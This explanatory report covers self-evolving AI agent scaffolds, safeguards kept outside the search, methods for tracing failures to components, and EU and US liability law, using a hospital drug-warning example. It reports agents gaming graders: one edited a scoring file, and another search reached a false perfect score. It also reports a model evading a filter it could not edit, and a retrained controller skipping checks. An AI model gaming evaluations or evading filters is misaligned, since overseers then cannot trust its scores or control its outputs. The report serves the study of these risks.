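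Safety improved much less on a broader test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The share of unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness on harmless requests also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to four parts of the scaffold: the system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of unsolved failures and a policy for tools. For each failure, another model identifies the part responsible and proposes a small edit to it. A validity check rejects edits that game the evaluator or remove abilities unnecessarily.

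Most of the drop in attack success came from the starting scaffold, which people had designed. It cut the average rate on Agent-SafetyBench from 34.6% with no defence to 8.6%, and the search then cut it to 5.5%. The search also raised the utility score under attack from 33.5% to 47.6%. The evolved scaffold lowered the harm score from 19.8% to 9.8% on AgentHarm, a benchmark not used in the search, which suggests that the search did more than fit its own tests.

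*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) improves the scaffold and then trains the model's weights to use it. With Qwen3.5-4B, successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose by about two percentage points. On AgentHarm, the refusal rate rose from 29% to 84%. Since the weights changed too, these results don't show what a scaffold can do for a frozen model. The method is closer to the joint training that Company B could try with a model it owned.

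Both the losses and the gains are consistent with the selection formula. A search makes whatever scores well more common, so the effect on safety depends largely on whether the score measures safety and how well it does so on cases not used in the search.

### Keeping safeguards out of reach

Several of these researchers advise putting the grader and the most important safeguards outside the part that the search can edit. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets its system change a local evaluator, which gives quick but possibly wrong feedback. The final evaluation comes from a separate external evaluator, such as a public leaderboard, that the system can't change.

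*Evolution Under Fire* shows how strict the separation can be. The candidate scaffold runs without network access or passwords and can't start other programs. It can request a model call or a tool, but software outside it makes the call and enforces a limit of 16 model calls per task. The search can therefore add any number of planners and checkers to a scaffold, but the scaffold can't get around the call limit or run a forbidden tool.

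Yu and colleagues' experiments in effect test this advice. Without the separation, the agent changed the scoring file and made the results meaningless. The separation prevented this, so it is clearly necessary. But it did not prevent the false perfect score, which came from a run in which the grader was protected from editing, the test environment had no network, and software restored any altered scoring files. The search could reach that score without changing the grader, by finding a scaffold that satisfied it.

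Yu and colleagues conclude that developers must judge safety on tasks that the search hasn't used. Such tasks would have exposed the false result, provided they measured security properly. But if developers again pick the best of 60 scaffolds, this time using the new tasks, the winner's score on those tasks will be too high on average, and they will need another set of tasks to measure it.

Safeguards that operate after release have a similar weakness. Suppose the hospital puts a filter around the search policy that blocks 99% of harmful drafts. With a harmful rate of 0.1%, 1,000 draws and the worst possible scorer, even this imperfect filter greatly reduces the chance of a harmful output, from 63% to about 1%.

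However, the calculation treats the 1% that gets through as fixed. If Company B retrains the controller with the filter in place, only drafts that pass will earn a reward. Training may then make harmful drafts rarer or harder for the filter to recognise. Both raise the reward, and B can't tell from the number of blocked drafts which has happened. MiniMax M3's evasion is a real example of the second outcome, since M3 couldn't edit the scanner.

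A filter also protects only against what it checks for. The hospital's filter checks for other patients' details, so it won't stop a letter that is missing a drug warning. If the controller has stopped consulting the database, protecting the filter won't restore the warning. The hospital would have to make the database check a fixed step that the controller can't skip.

Even fixed checks on every edit can miss a danger that arises from two edits together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles access to accounts. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised people in the prompt, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update passes its own check, but together they let Bob into the account. To catch this, a safeguard would have to examine the combined scaffold or the attempted access itself.

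## How can a harmful outcome be traced to one component?

Suppose the pneumonia patient in the hospital example already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and goes home with clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Taken together, the drugs can cause severe muscle damage, so the hospital's pharmacist has written in the record that the patient must stop simvastatin until the antibiotic course ends.

Company B's controller leaves this warning out and prompts Company A's model only to list the patient's current medicines with their doses. The model lists all nine correctly. Since being retrained, the controller queries Company C's database less often, and it skips the interaction check. A doctor signs the letter, and a prescribing tool that the hospital has added sends the whole list to a pharmacy. The patient takes both drugs and is soon back in hospital.

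An investigator could ask of each part whether a different one in its place would have prevented the harm:

| Part | Replacement | Harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | One that passes on the pharmacist's warning | Yes |
| A's model | One that points out dangerous pairs without being asked | Yes |
| Prescribing tool | One that refuses dangerous pairs | Yes |
| Doctor | One who rereads the pharmacist's notes before signing | Yes |
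| C's database | A more complete one | No, because the controller never called it |
| Filter | A stricter check for other patients' details | No |

Each answer depends on the replacement. The "yes" for A's model assumes a replacement that does more than its instruction asked. An ordinary rival model would probably have returned the same list, so with that replacement the answer would be "no".

The test can also fail to identify any faulty component when there are two. Suppose A's model tends to ignore warnings even when they are in its prompt. Repairing the controller alone then changes nothing. Switching only to a model that heeds warnings also changes nothing, because the controller still doesn't pass them on. The outcome improves only when both are changed. Faults do combine in practice. *VERSE* (2026) describes an experiment in which errors were planted in 297 successful agent runs, which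 were then replayed. Two errors planted together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either error alone.

### Reading the log

The easiest way to look for a cause is to read the log, or to have a language model read it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The highest accuracy achieved by automatic methods was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

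Newer methods score higher. *AgenTracer* trained an eight-billion-parameter model for this job, and it beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Better logs help too. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that developers could not reliably assign at least 21% of its failures from such logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete inputs, which includes the planning and tool-use modules of a single-agent scaffold. These are the results for one method of reading the logs:

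| What the reader has | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The hospital case shows why inputs matter. In a log of outputs alone, A's model appears to have ignored a dangerous pair of drugs. Its input shows that nobody asked the model about drug interactions and that the warning never reached it.

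Logs can also be used to sort failures by type. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure from the logs of seven multi-agent systems. One kind, withheld information, closely resembles the hospital case. In their example, an agent in charge of a phone app doesn't tell the supervising agent what format a username needs, and the supervisor doesn't ask, so the supervisor's logins keep failing. Correcting either agent would probably have solved the problem.

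*VERSE* found that readers identified the kind of planted error much more reliably than the step where it occurred. But identifying the kind of error doesn't show that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Cemri and colleagues found that failures to verify the work also appear frequently in successful runs. Someone who reads only failed runs could therefore blame a missing check that made no difference.

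#### What the scores measure

A benchmark for tracing failures to their source needs correct answers, but experts often disagree about them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every step of 289 logs differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they see the first mistake in different places. The paper therefore accepts several answers for the same failure. Language models score considerably better under that rule, provided they get several tries.

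A method can also score well without analyzing the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always names the last step, and it was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. They then replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents to look for an action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still reach the goal, and the label went by convention to the point where it stopped, which is near the end.

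The hospital's missing warning is an omission of this kind. Until the prescribing tool sent the list, a later step could still have added the warning, so the harm became unavoidable only at the last step.

Researchers can label the cause of a failure more reliably by introducing the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases in which the outcome changes from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

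However, planted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one of the agent systems, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. The trained models had learned to find where the text stops, so their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps.

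Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark with both planted and natural failures. A word-based classifier that looked at one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A hospital investigates natural failures, so a high score on planted ones is weak evidence that a method would work there.

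### Replaying the run with one part swapped

An investigator who can rerun the system doesn't have to guess from the log. Before blaming any part, it makes sense to rule out the equipment around it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises for coding agents. In the hospital, the record system might have failed to deliver the pharmacist's note in the first place. If it did deliver the note, a replay goes like this:

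1. Restore the files, databases and conversation to their state just before the controller wrote its instruction, in a test environment that can't reach a real pharmacy.
2. Change one thing. Here the investigator adds the pharmacist's warning to the instruction.
3. Let all the other parts continue on their own to the end, and record whether the dangerous list goes out.
4. Repeat this many times, because the models' outputs vary.
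5. Do the same with the original instruction, and subtract.

If step t is the point of the change, a is the original action and a′ is the replacement, the effect is

$$E=P(\text{harm}\mid \text{replay from }t\text{ with }a)-P(\text{harm}\mid \text{replay from }t\text{ with }a')$$

Suppose the list goes out in 18 of 20 replays with the original instruction and in 1 of 20 with the warning added. The estimated effect is then 85 percentage points.

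The fifth step works like a placebo in a drug trial, since some failed runs succeed the second time without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Replaying an agent's own action from a random step of a failed run led to success 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

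Canale and Soulis gave 13 leading models the full logs of 62 failures and asked each model for one replacement action. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

One failed run, in which an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, illustrates how several repairs can work:

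| Model | Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Rewrite the email to the customer (step 43) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up a particular order (step 34) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Change the amount of a refund (step 42) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped, but the change at step 42 made things worse. A label would have had to name a single step as correct. Canale and Soulis found that scoring models against such labels would also rank them differently than scoring them on repairs. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run went wrong, but came eighth at repairing runs.

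#### How many replays are enough

Five replays are enough for an average over 62 failures but too few for a single failure. If the true harm rate is 80% with the original part and 60% with the replacement, five replays of each give a standard error of about 28 points, which is larger than the 20-point difference being measured. A hundred replays of each reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

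The choice of which step to replay is also unstable. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna for a second diagnosis of every failure, it picked the same step 74% of the time, and the measured effect for a given failure changed by 21 points on average. They also kept only failures that recurred when an agent tried again. A harm that happened once in ten thousand letters may not recur in a hundred replays, and the method cannot measure a step's effect on a harm that doesn't recur.

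A quicker test reruns only one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the context a model had at a suspicious point to check whether missing information explains the mistake. In the hospital, Company B could add the pharmacist's warning to that one call to A's model and look at the reply. This takes minutes and requires no copy of the hospital's records system, but it doesn't show whether the doctor or the prescribing tool would have stopped the harm later.

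If several parts interact, the investigator can replay every combination of old and new parts and calculate Shapley values, as for scores. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for the steps of a run, but has so far validated the method only on synthetic cases. Even a perfect calculation may not single out one component. For example, if replacing any one of the controller, the model and the tool would have prevented the harm, each gets a Shapley value of one third.

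### When the replay is a different run

All of this assumes that the restored system matches the one that failed. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this assumption on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They reran the recorded code without querying a language model, which removes the largest source of variation. Only 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and final verdict. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text. Comparing only the database changes and verdict shrinks the gap between the two procedures from 26 runs to 4.

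Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that replays can agree with each other and still differ from the original run, so an investigator who compares only the replays would miss the error. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one several times. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well removed the differences. They want researchers to report how well an unedited replay matches the original run, which was not reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

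With a closed model, exact replay may be impossible. Company B can call A's model but can't save its internal state or fix its random choices, so B has to compare rates over many replays. If A has withdrawn the version that wrote the list, B can't run those replays.

Hidden routing makes it harder for an outside investigator to trace a failure. Sakana AI's Fugu, for example, looks like one model to the customer. If a request goes to Claude the first time and to GPT-5.5 when the customer replays it, the customer may attribute the difference in results to whatever they changed on purpose. Only the company that runs the controller can keep the worker model fixed or disclose which one was used.

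It is hard to trace an outcome to one component when the components were trained together, even if the investigator has all of them. In the system of Tang and colleagues, the model ran fewer tests as training went on, and the submission tool ran them instead. If an investigator puts the old tool back, untested repairs get through, so the tool seems to determine the outcome. Putting the old model back might change little, because the new tool still runs the tests. The investigator would then attribute the outcome to the tool, although the model's testing habit changed in the same training run. More generally, replacing one of two components that were trained together measures both the quality of the replacement and how badly it fits with the other component.

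### Dividing a reward during training

Developers face the same problem when they train several agents together. The team gets one reward at the end, so developers need methods for working out which agents' choices to encourage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews these methods.

The simplest is to give everyone the full team reward. If the controller omits the warning and the letter fails, training discourages the controller's instruction but also the model's perfectly accurate list. Over many runs such errors average out, but the signal gets weaker as the team grows, a problem that Zhang calls credit diffusion. A simplified case shows how quickly. Suppose the reward R is the sum of N independent contributions c₁ to c_N with equal variance. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the reward is then

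$$\mathrm{corr}(c_i,R)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

The value is 0.5 with 4 agents and 0.1 with 100. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a commercial system trained to coordinate agents, can run up to 100 subagents at once.

A more precise approach resembles swap-and-replay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which freezes the history h before one agent's message, samples alternative messages and compares the results. In its basic form, the credit for the original message m is

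$$A(m)=R(h,m)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(h,m_k)$$

Suppose a safe letter scores 1 and a dangerous one 0, and the controller's original instruction led to a dangerous letter. Of four alternative instructions, three include the warning and lead to safe letters. The alternatives average 0.75, so the original instruction gets a credit of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. If four alternative replies from A's model to the same poor instruction all lead to dangerous letters too, the model's original reply gets a credit of 0 − 0 = 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

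This precision takes a lot of compute because the run must be continued several times for every message. Of the 84 works and systems in Zhang's collection, only two assign rewards to individual messages, and only C3 does so by comparing alternatives.

Sakana AI's Conductor and NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra train only the controller, so they don't have to divide the reward between components. The controller is rewarded or penalised for everything its workers do, including mistakes that no instruction could have prevented. This teaches it to avoid unreliable workers, but the reward doesn't measure how well the controller did its own job.

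A method of dividing rewards also cannot correct a wrong reward. Company B's controller received the full reward of 1 for the dangerous letter because the doctor signed it unedited, so even a perfect division of that reward would not penalize any component.

### Cause, prevention and fault

In the hospital case, the controller, the model, the prescribing tool and the doctor were each a cause in the sense that a suitable replacement would have changed the outcome, but some were better able to prevent it than others. The doctor could open the whole record, and the controller had the pharmacist's note. A's model received only a request for a list, though it could have recognised the dangerous pair of drugs from general knowledge. The prescribing tool had both drug names but no rule for comparing them.

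A model that can explain a failure afterwards can't necessarily prevent it. Canale and Soulis also had models supervise the recorded runs step by step. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one, but didn't know whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards but only 30.6 points as a live supervisor. As a supervisor, it often stepped in too early and had the agent read another document, and the agent could still make its mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant gap.

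To be at fault, a component must also have failed to meet a standard. Chen and colleagues build such a standard into their labels. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then. By that rule, the hospital's doctor might be at fault rather than the controller, even though the controller made the first mistake. People outside the software can also share the blame. *POIROT* (2026), a test of fault-finding in a simulated medical team, includes a case in which a parent presses the team to provide more treatment sessions than the protocol specifies.

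Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because parts that all work as designed can still cause an accident together. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, as engineers expected they might, and the software registered it as a touchdown and shut off the engines. On this view, investigators at the hospital should ask why nothing in the system made sure that a pharmacist's warning reached the patient, rather than look for a broken component.

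That is right about accidents, but individual parts can still be tested. Leveson's own method starts from a danger to the whole system and derives constraints for each part. In the hospital, one constraint could be that the controller must copy every pharmacist's warning about a medicine into any instruction about that medicine. Evaluators could run the controller on a thousand old records with such warnings and check whether its instructions include them. They could also send the prescribing tool a list of dangerous pairs and check that it refuses each one unless a doctor overrides it.

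A part must be able to meet its duty, and the duty must exist before the accident. Making the doctor responsible for every error in every letter would formally settle who is at fault, but a doctor with sixty letters to sign can't reread sixty records. If Company B had accepted the duty to pass on warnings, its controller would be at fault, whatever a court might decide about the company. If nobody had assigned that duty to any part, the replays would still show several causes, but no part would have broken a rule.

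The hospital may also decide to change a part that wasn't faulty. Adding one line to a table will make the prescribing tool block simvastatin with clarithromycin, and the rule will still work after Company B retrains its controller again.

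## Who answers for a system built from separately trained parts?

Replays can show that a different controller would have prevented the harm to the pneumonia patient. They don't settle who owes the patient compensation, or who should have tested the product before the hospital bought it, because lawmakers assign those responsibilities to people and companies rather than to components.

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, where two laws matter most. The AI Act sets duties for companies that make, sell or use AI, and regulators enforce it with fines. The Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate a person injured by a defective product. A company can comply with the AI Act and still owe damages under the directive.

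### Model, system and deployer

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and another for AI systems, which often contain such models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes three roles under the Act: the provider of a model, the provider of a system, and the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority.

Company A is the provider of a model because it sells access through an API, which counts as putting the model on the market under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Company B is the provider of a system because it built the product and sells it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer. Company C has none of these roles because its database isn't AI, but it has some duties as B's supplier.

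The line between model and system is less clear than these roles suggest. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, says that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The Act doesn't define an agent, so the Service Desk can't be more precise than "typically". Sun and colleagues warn that a vague boundary can put duties on the wrong company, make two companies do the same work, or leave a gap where no regulator can enforce the rules.

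### Does training a controller change A's model?

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines reserve this for changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a practical test, they compare the computation used for the modification, C_mod, with the computation used to train the original model, C_orig. The company becomes a provider if

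$$C_{\text{mod}}>\tfrac13\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

If the company doesn't know C_orig and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other, so the limits become about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²².

B never updates the weights of A's model, so C_mod is zero and B does not become its provider, no matter how much B trains the controller. The same applies to a scaffold that a program like Meta-Harness finds by rewriting code.

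On the most natural reading of the guidelines, B has made a new system out of an old model, even though the *StarHarness* search more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score on IT tasks. That is surely a significant change, and a regulator could object that the one-third test is only indicative and that what matters is whether capabilities changed. But the guidelines refer to changes in the *model's* capabilities, and they treat building a model into a system as a separate matter.

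The test is a poor measure of changes in capability even when someone alters the weights. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning is cheap, so a company could improve a model a great deal and stay far below the one-third threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

Fine-tuning through an API is a harder case because B supplies the training examples but A runs the training and keeps the weights, so it is unclear which of them modified the model. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and list control over the weights as an important factor, which suggests that A did.

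### Is the controller a general-purpose model itself?

The controller is also a trained network, so it could itself be a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines' indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions is still exempt if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that only transcribes speech.

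Sakana AI's research controller, the Conductor, makes a good test case because its starting point is public. It began as Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters and which Alibaba trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

$$6\times(7.6\times10^{9})\times(1.8\times10^{13})\approx 8.2\times10^{23}$$

The starting model's training compute was about eight times the threshold. To become the provider of the modified model, Sakana AI would have had to use a third of the starting model's compute, or 2.7 × 10²³ operations. Its training run produced 51,200 plans. If each plan ran to 2,000 tokens, the updates took about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the required amount is almost 60,000 times larger.

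The run also included perhaps 150,000 calls to worker models. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, so these calls probably don't count. Including them would hardly matter, because reaching the threshold would have required each call to process about 900,000 tokens in a network with a trillion active parameters.

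If B built its controller in the same way, the developer of the original open model would keep the duties for that model, and B would have no duties as a model provider. Yet B's training taught the network to leave out the pharmacist's warning, and only the rules for systems could make B responsible for that.

Suppose B had instead trained a controller from scratch with more than 10²³ operations. If the controller could only pick workers and write instructions for them, it would probably be exempt, like the speech transcriber. B's customers might still regard it as general, since the product can answer almost any question. But by Sun and colleagues' definition the workers are separate models, so their abilities belong to the system rather than to the controller. The Act also has a category for such a product, the general-purpose AI *system*.

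Sakana AI's commercial product, Fugu, is harder to classify. Only Fugu-Ultra generates text when it assigns work. Sakana AI markets the whole system as "a single foundation model", but the legal test depends on what the network can do and how much computation went into it. According to *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, the company hasn't disclosed which language model it started from or how many parameters the controllers have, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation was used.

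### What A owes, and what it has to test

As a model provider, A must keep technical documentation up to date and share it with companies that build on the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A must then also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A must keep assessing the risks after release.

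A can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere have signed it, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. In the Code's safety chapter, which concerns models with systemic risk, signatories commit to drawing out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, including scaffolding, tools and extra computation. Their test setup should match the way they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Where misuse is the concern, it should also match what a realistic attacker could achieve.

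A should therefore test its model in the kind of scaffold that hospitals and software companies use. It can't test B's controller before B has trained it, and the Code doesn't require it to. AAIF also points out that a model provider's compliance work doesn't cover an agent that another company builds on the model, so B would have to run its own tests even if A's were excellent.

### Duties along the supply chain

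B's heaviest duties depend on whether its product is "high-risk". Product law is one route into that category. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Software that checks for drug interactions to guide treatment is probably a medical device, while software that only formats letters probably isn't. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so B might not avoid the category by arguing that each part is harmless by itself.

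If the product is high-risk, Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides responsibilities between the companies. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current wording, including changes the EU made in July 2026.

B must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component, including A and C, that specifies the information, technical access and other help B needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. C would have to tell B what B needs to know about the database, which could reasonably include a warning before the format changes.

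The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the explicit mention of AI models and made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. This gives B some leverage over A, but the two still negotiate the details, and A may have thousands of customers like B.

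#### When the hospital becomes the provider

Another company takes over as provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes a provider if it gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it when assessing the system, and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.

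The hospital's letter template is unlikely to qualify, since B presumably expected customers to use their own. The prescribing tool might qualify, because B sold a product that drafts letters for a doctor to sign, and the hospital connected it to a tool that sends medicine lists to pharmacies. If B's assessment didn't cover that use, the hospital may have become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing.

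B would then no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help the hospital comply. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. On a literal reading, the hospital would also need a written agreement with A, a company it has never dealt with.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research by Cobbe and colleagues, who use the term "accountability horizon" for how little companies can see of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. The hospital can see B but may not know which version of A's model wrote a letter.

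#### When B retrains the controller

B is already the provider, so it keeps its duties when it retrains the controller, but a substantial modification would require a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, as long as the provider planned and documented the changes in advance. B could record that it will retrain the controller every month and that the share of letters missing a pharmacist's warning will stay below a stated limit. If a retrained controller exceeded the limit, B would have to assess the system again.

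*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. B's controller is an easier case because B has both the old and new versions and can run them on the same records. A's model is harder for B to control, because A can update it behind the API and so change B's system without B doing anything. Article 25 doesn't make clear whether A has then modified B's system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on both supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification.

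#### The new timetable

Most of Article 25's duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them along with other rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
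| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

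So A has duties today, while B's duties for a high-risk medical product start in August 2028. Even then, these rules cover a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) B could keep its older product outside the rules by avoiding significant design changes, which might discourage it from replacing a controller that omits warnings.

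Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises many systems made by the same company or group as the model, but not medical devices. For the hospital's product, the AI Office would be responsible for A's model and a national authority for B's system. An investigation of the patient's injury might need both authorities.

### Who pays the patient

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. A claimant has to show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

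The Directive counts software as a product. It extends this strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. B is therefore the manufacturer of the hospital's product, and A is the manufacturer of a component.

C's position is less obvious. Information alone, such as the contents of an e-book, isn't a product under the Directive. But a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions can be a component, and the Directive gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. C's database seems closer to the traffic data than to the e-book.

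If B's product came under the new rules, the patient's claims might look like this:

| Party | Likely position |
|---|---|
| B | Liable if leaving out a pharmacist's warning makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| A | Liable only if its model was defective and made B's product defective. A can argue that the fault was in B's design, since the model received a request for a list and listed the medicines correctly |
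| C | Probably not liable, because the controller never called the database |
| Hospital | Not a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the product, but it may be liable for negligence under national law |

The patient doesn't have to work out each party's share, because they can claim the full amount from any liable company. The liable companies then divide it among themselves. B can't reduce the payment by arguing that the doctor should have read the notes. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. This helps a patient who can't access B's logs or run the replays an investigator would want.

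The Directive also treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the change didn't affect. The hospital may have taken on this role as well when it added the prescribing tool. B can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the sale, because it controls the software updates. Retraining that substantially changes an older product could bring that product under the new rules.

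The Commission's one-third test does not apply here because its guidelines expressly exclude liability law. A court could find that B's controller made the product defective even though B used very little computation to train it.

Some difficulties remain under strict liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and many parties share responsibility. The new Directive eases the problem of tracing harms for patients, but B may still need technical evidence to recover part of the payment from A.

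### Three American states

Three US states have passed laws for the most advanced models, all much narrower than the EU's rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes a developer's later fine-tuning but not other companies' work on scaffolds. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

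New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to file a report. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

In all three states, whether the law applies depends partly on the size of the model, and the duties fall on the model's developer, not on whoever assembles a system. Company A might be covered, but B, C and the hospital almost certainly wouldn't be. The patient's injury is also far too small to count as a catastrophe, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An American patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

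### Contracts, and why Fugu stayed out of Europe

Model providers also set rules in their contracts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. A hospital can satisfy this rule by having a doctor sign each letter, but the patient's case shows that a signature is a weak check on what the letter leaves out.

Other terms matter more to companies that train controllers. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred customers from using its service to build a competing product, train competing models or resell the service without approval. A company might come close to breaking all three rules if its controller sends work to Claude and the company presents the result as the controller's own. It isn't obvious whether a network that learns only *when* to call Claude competes with Claude.

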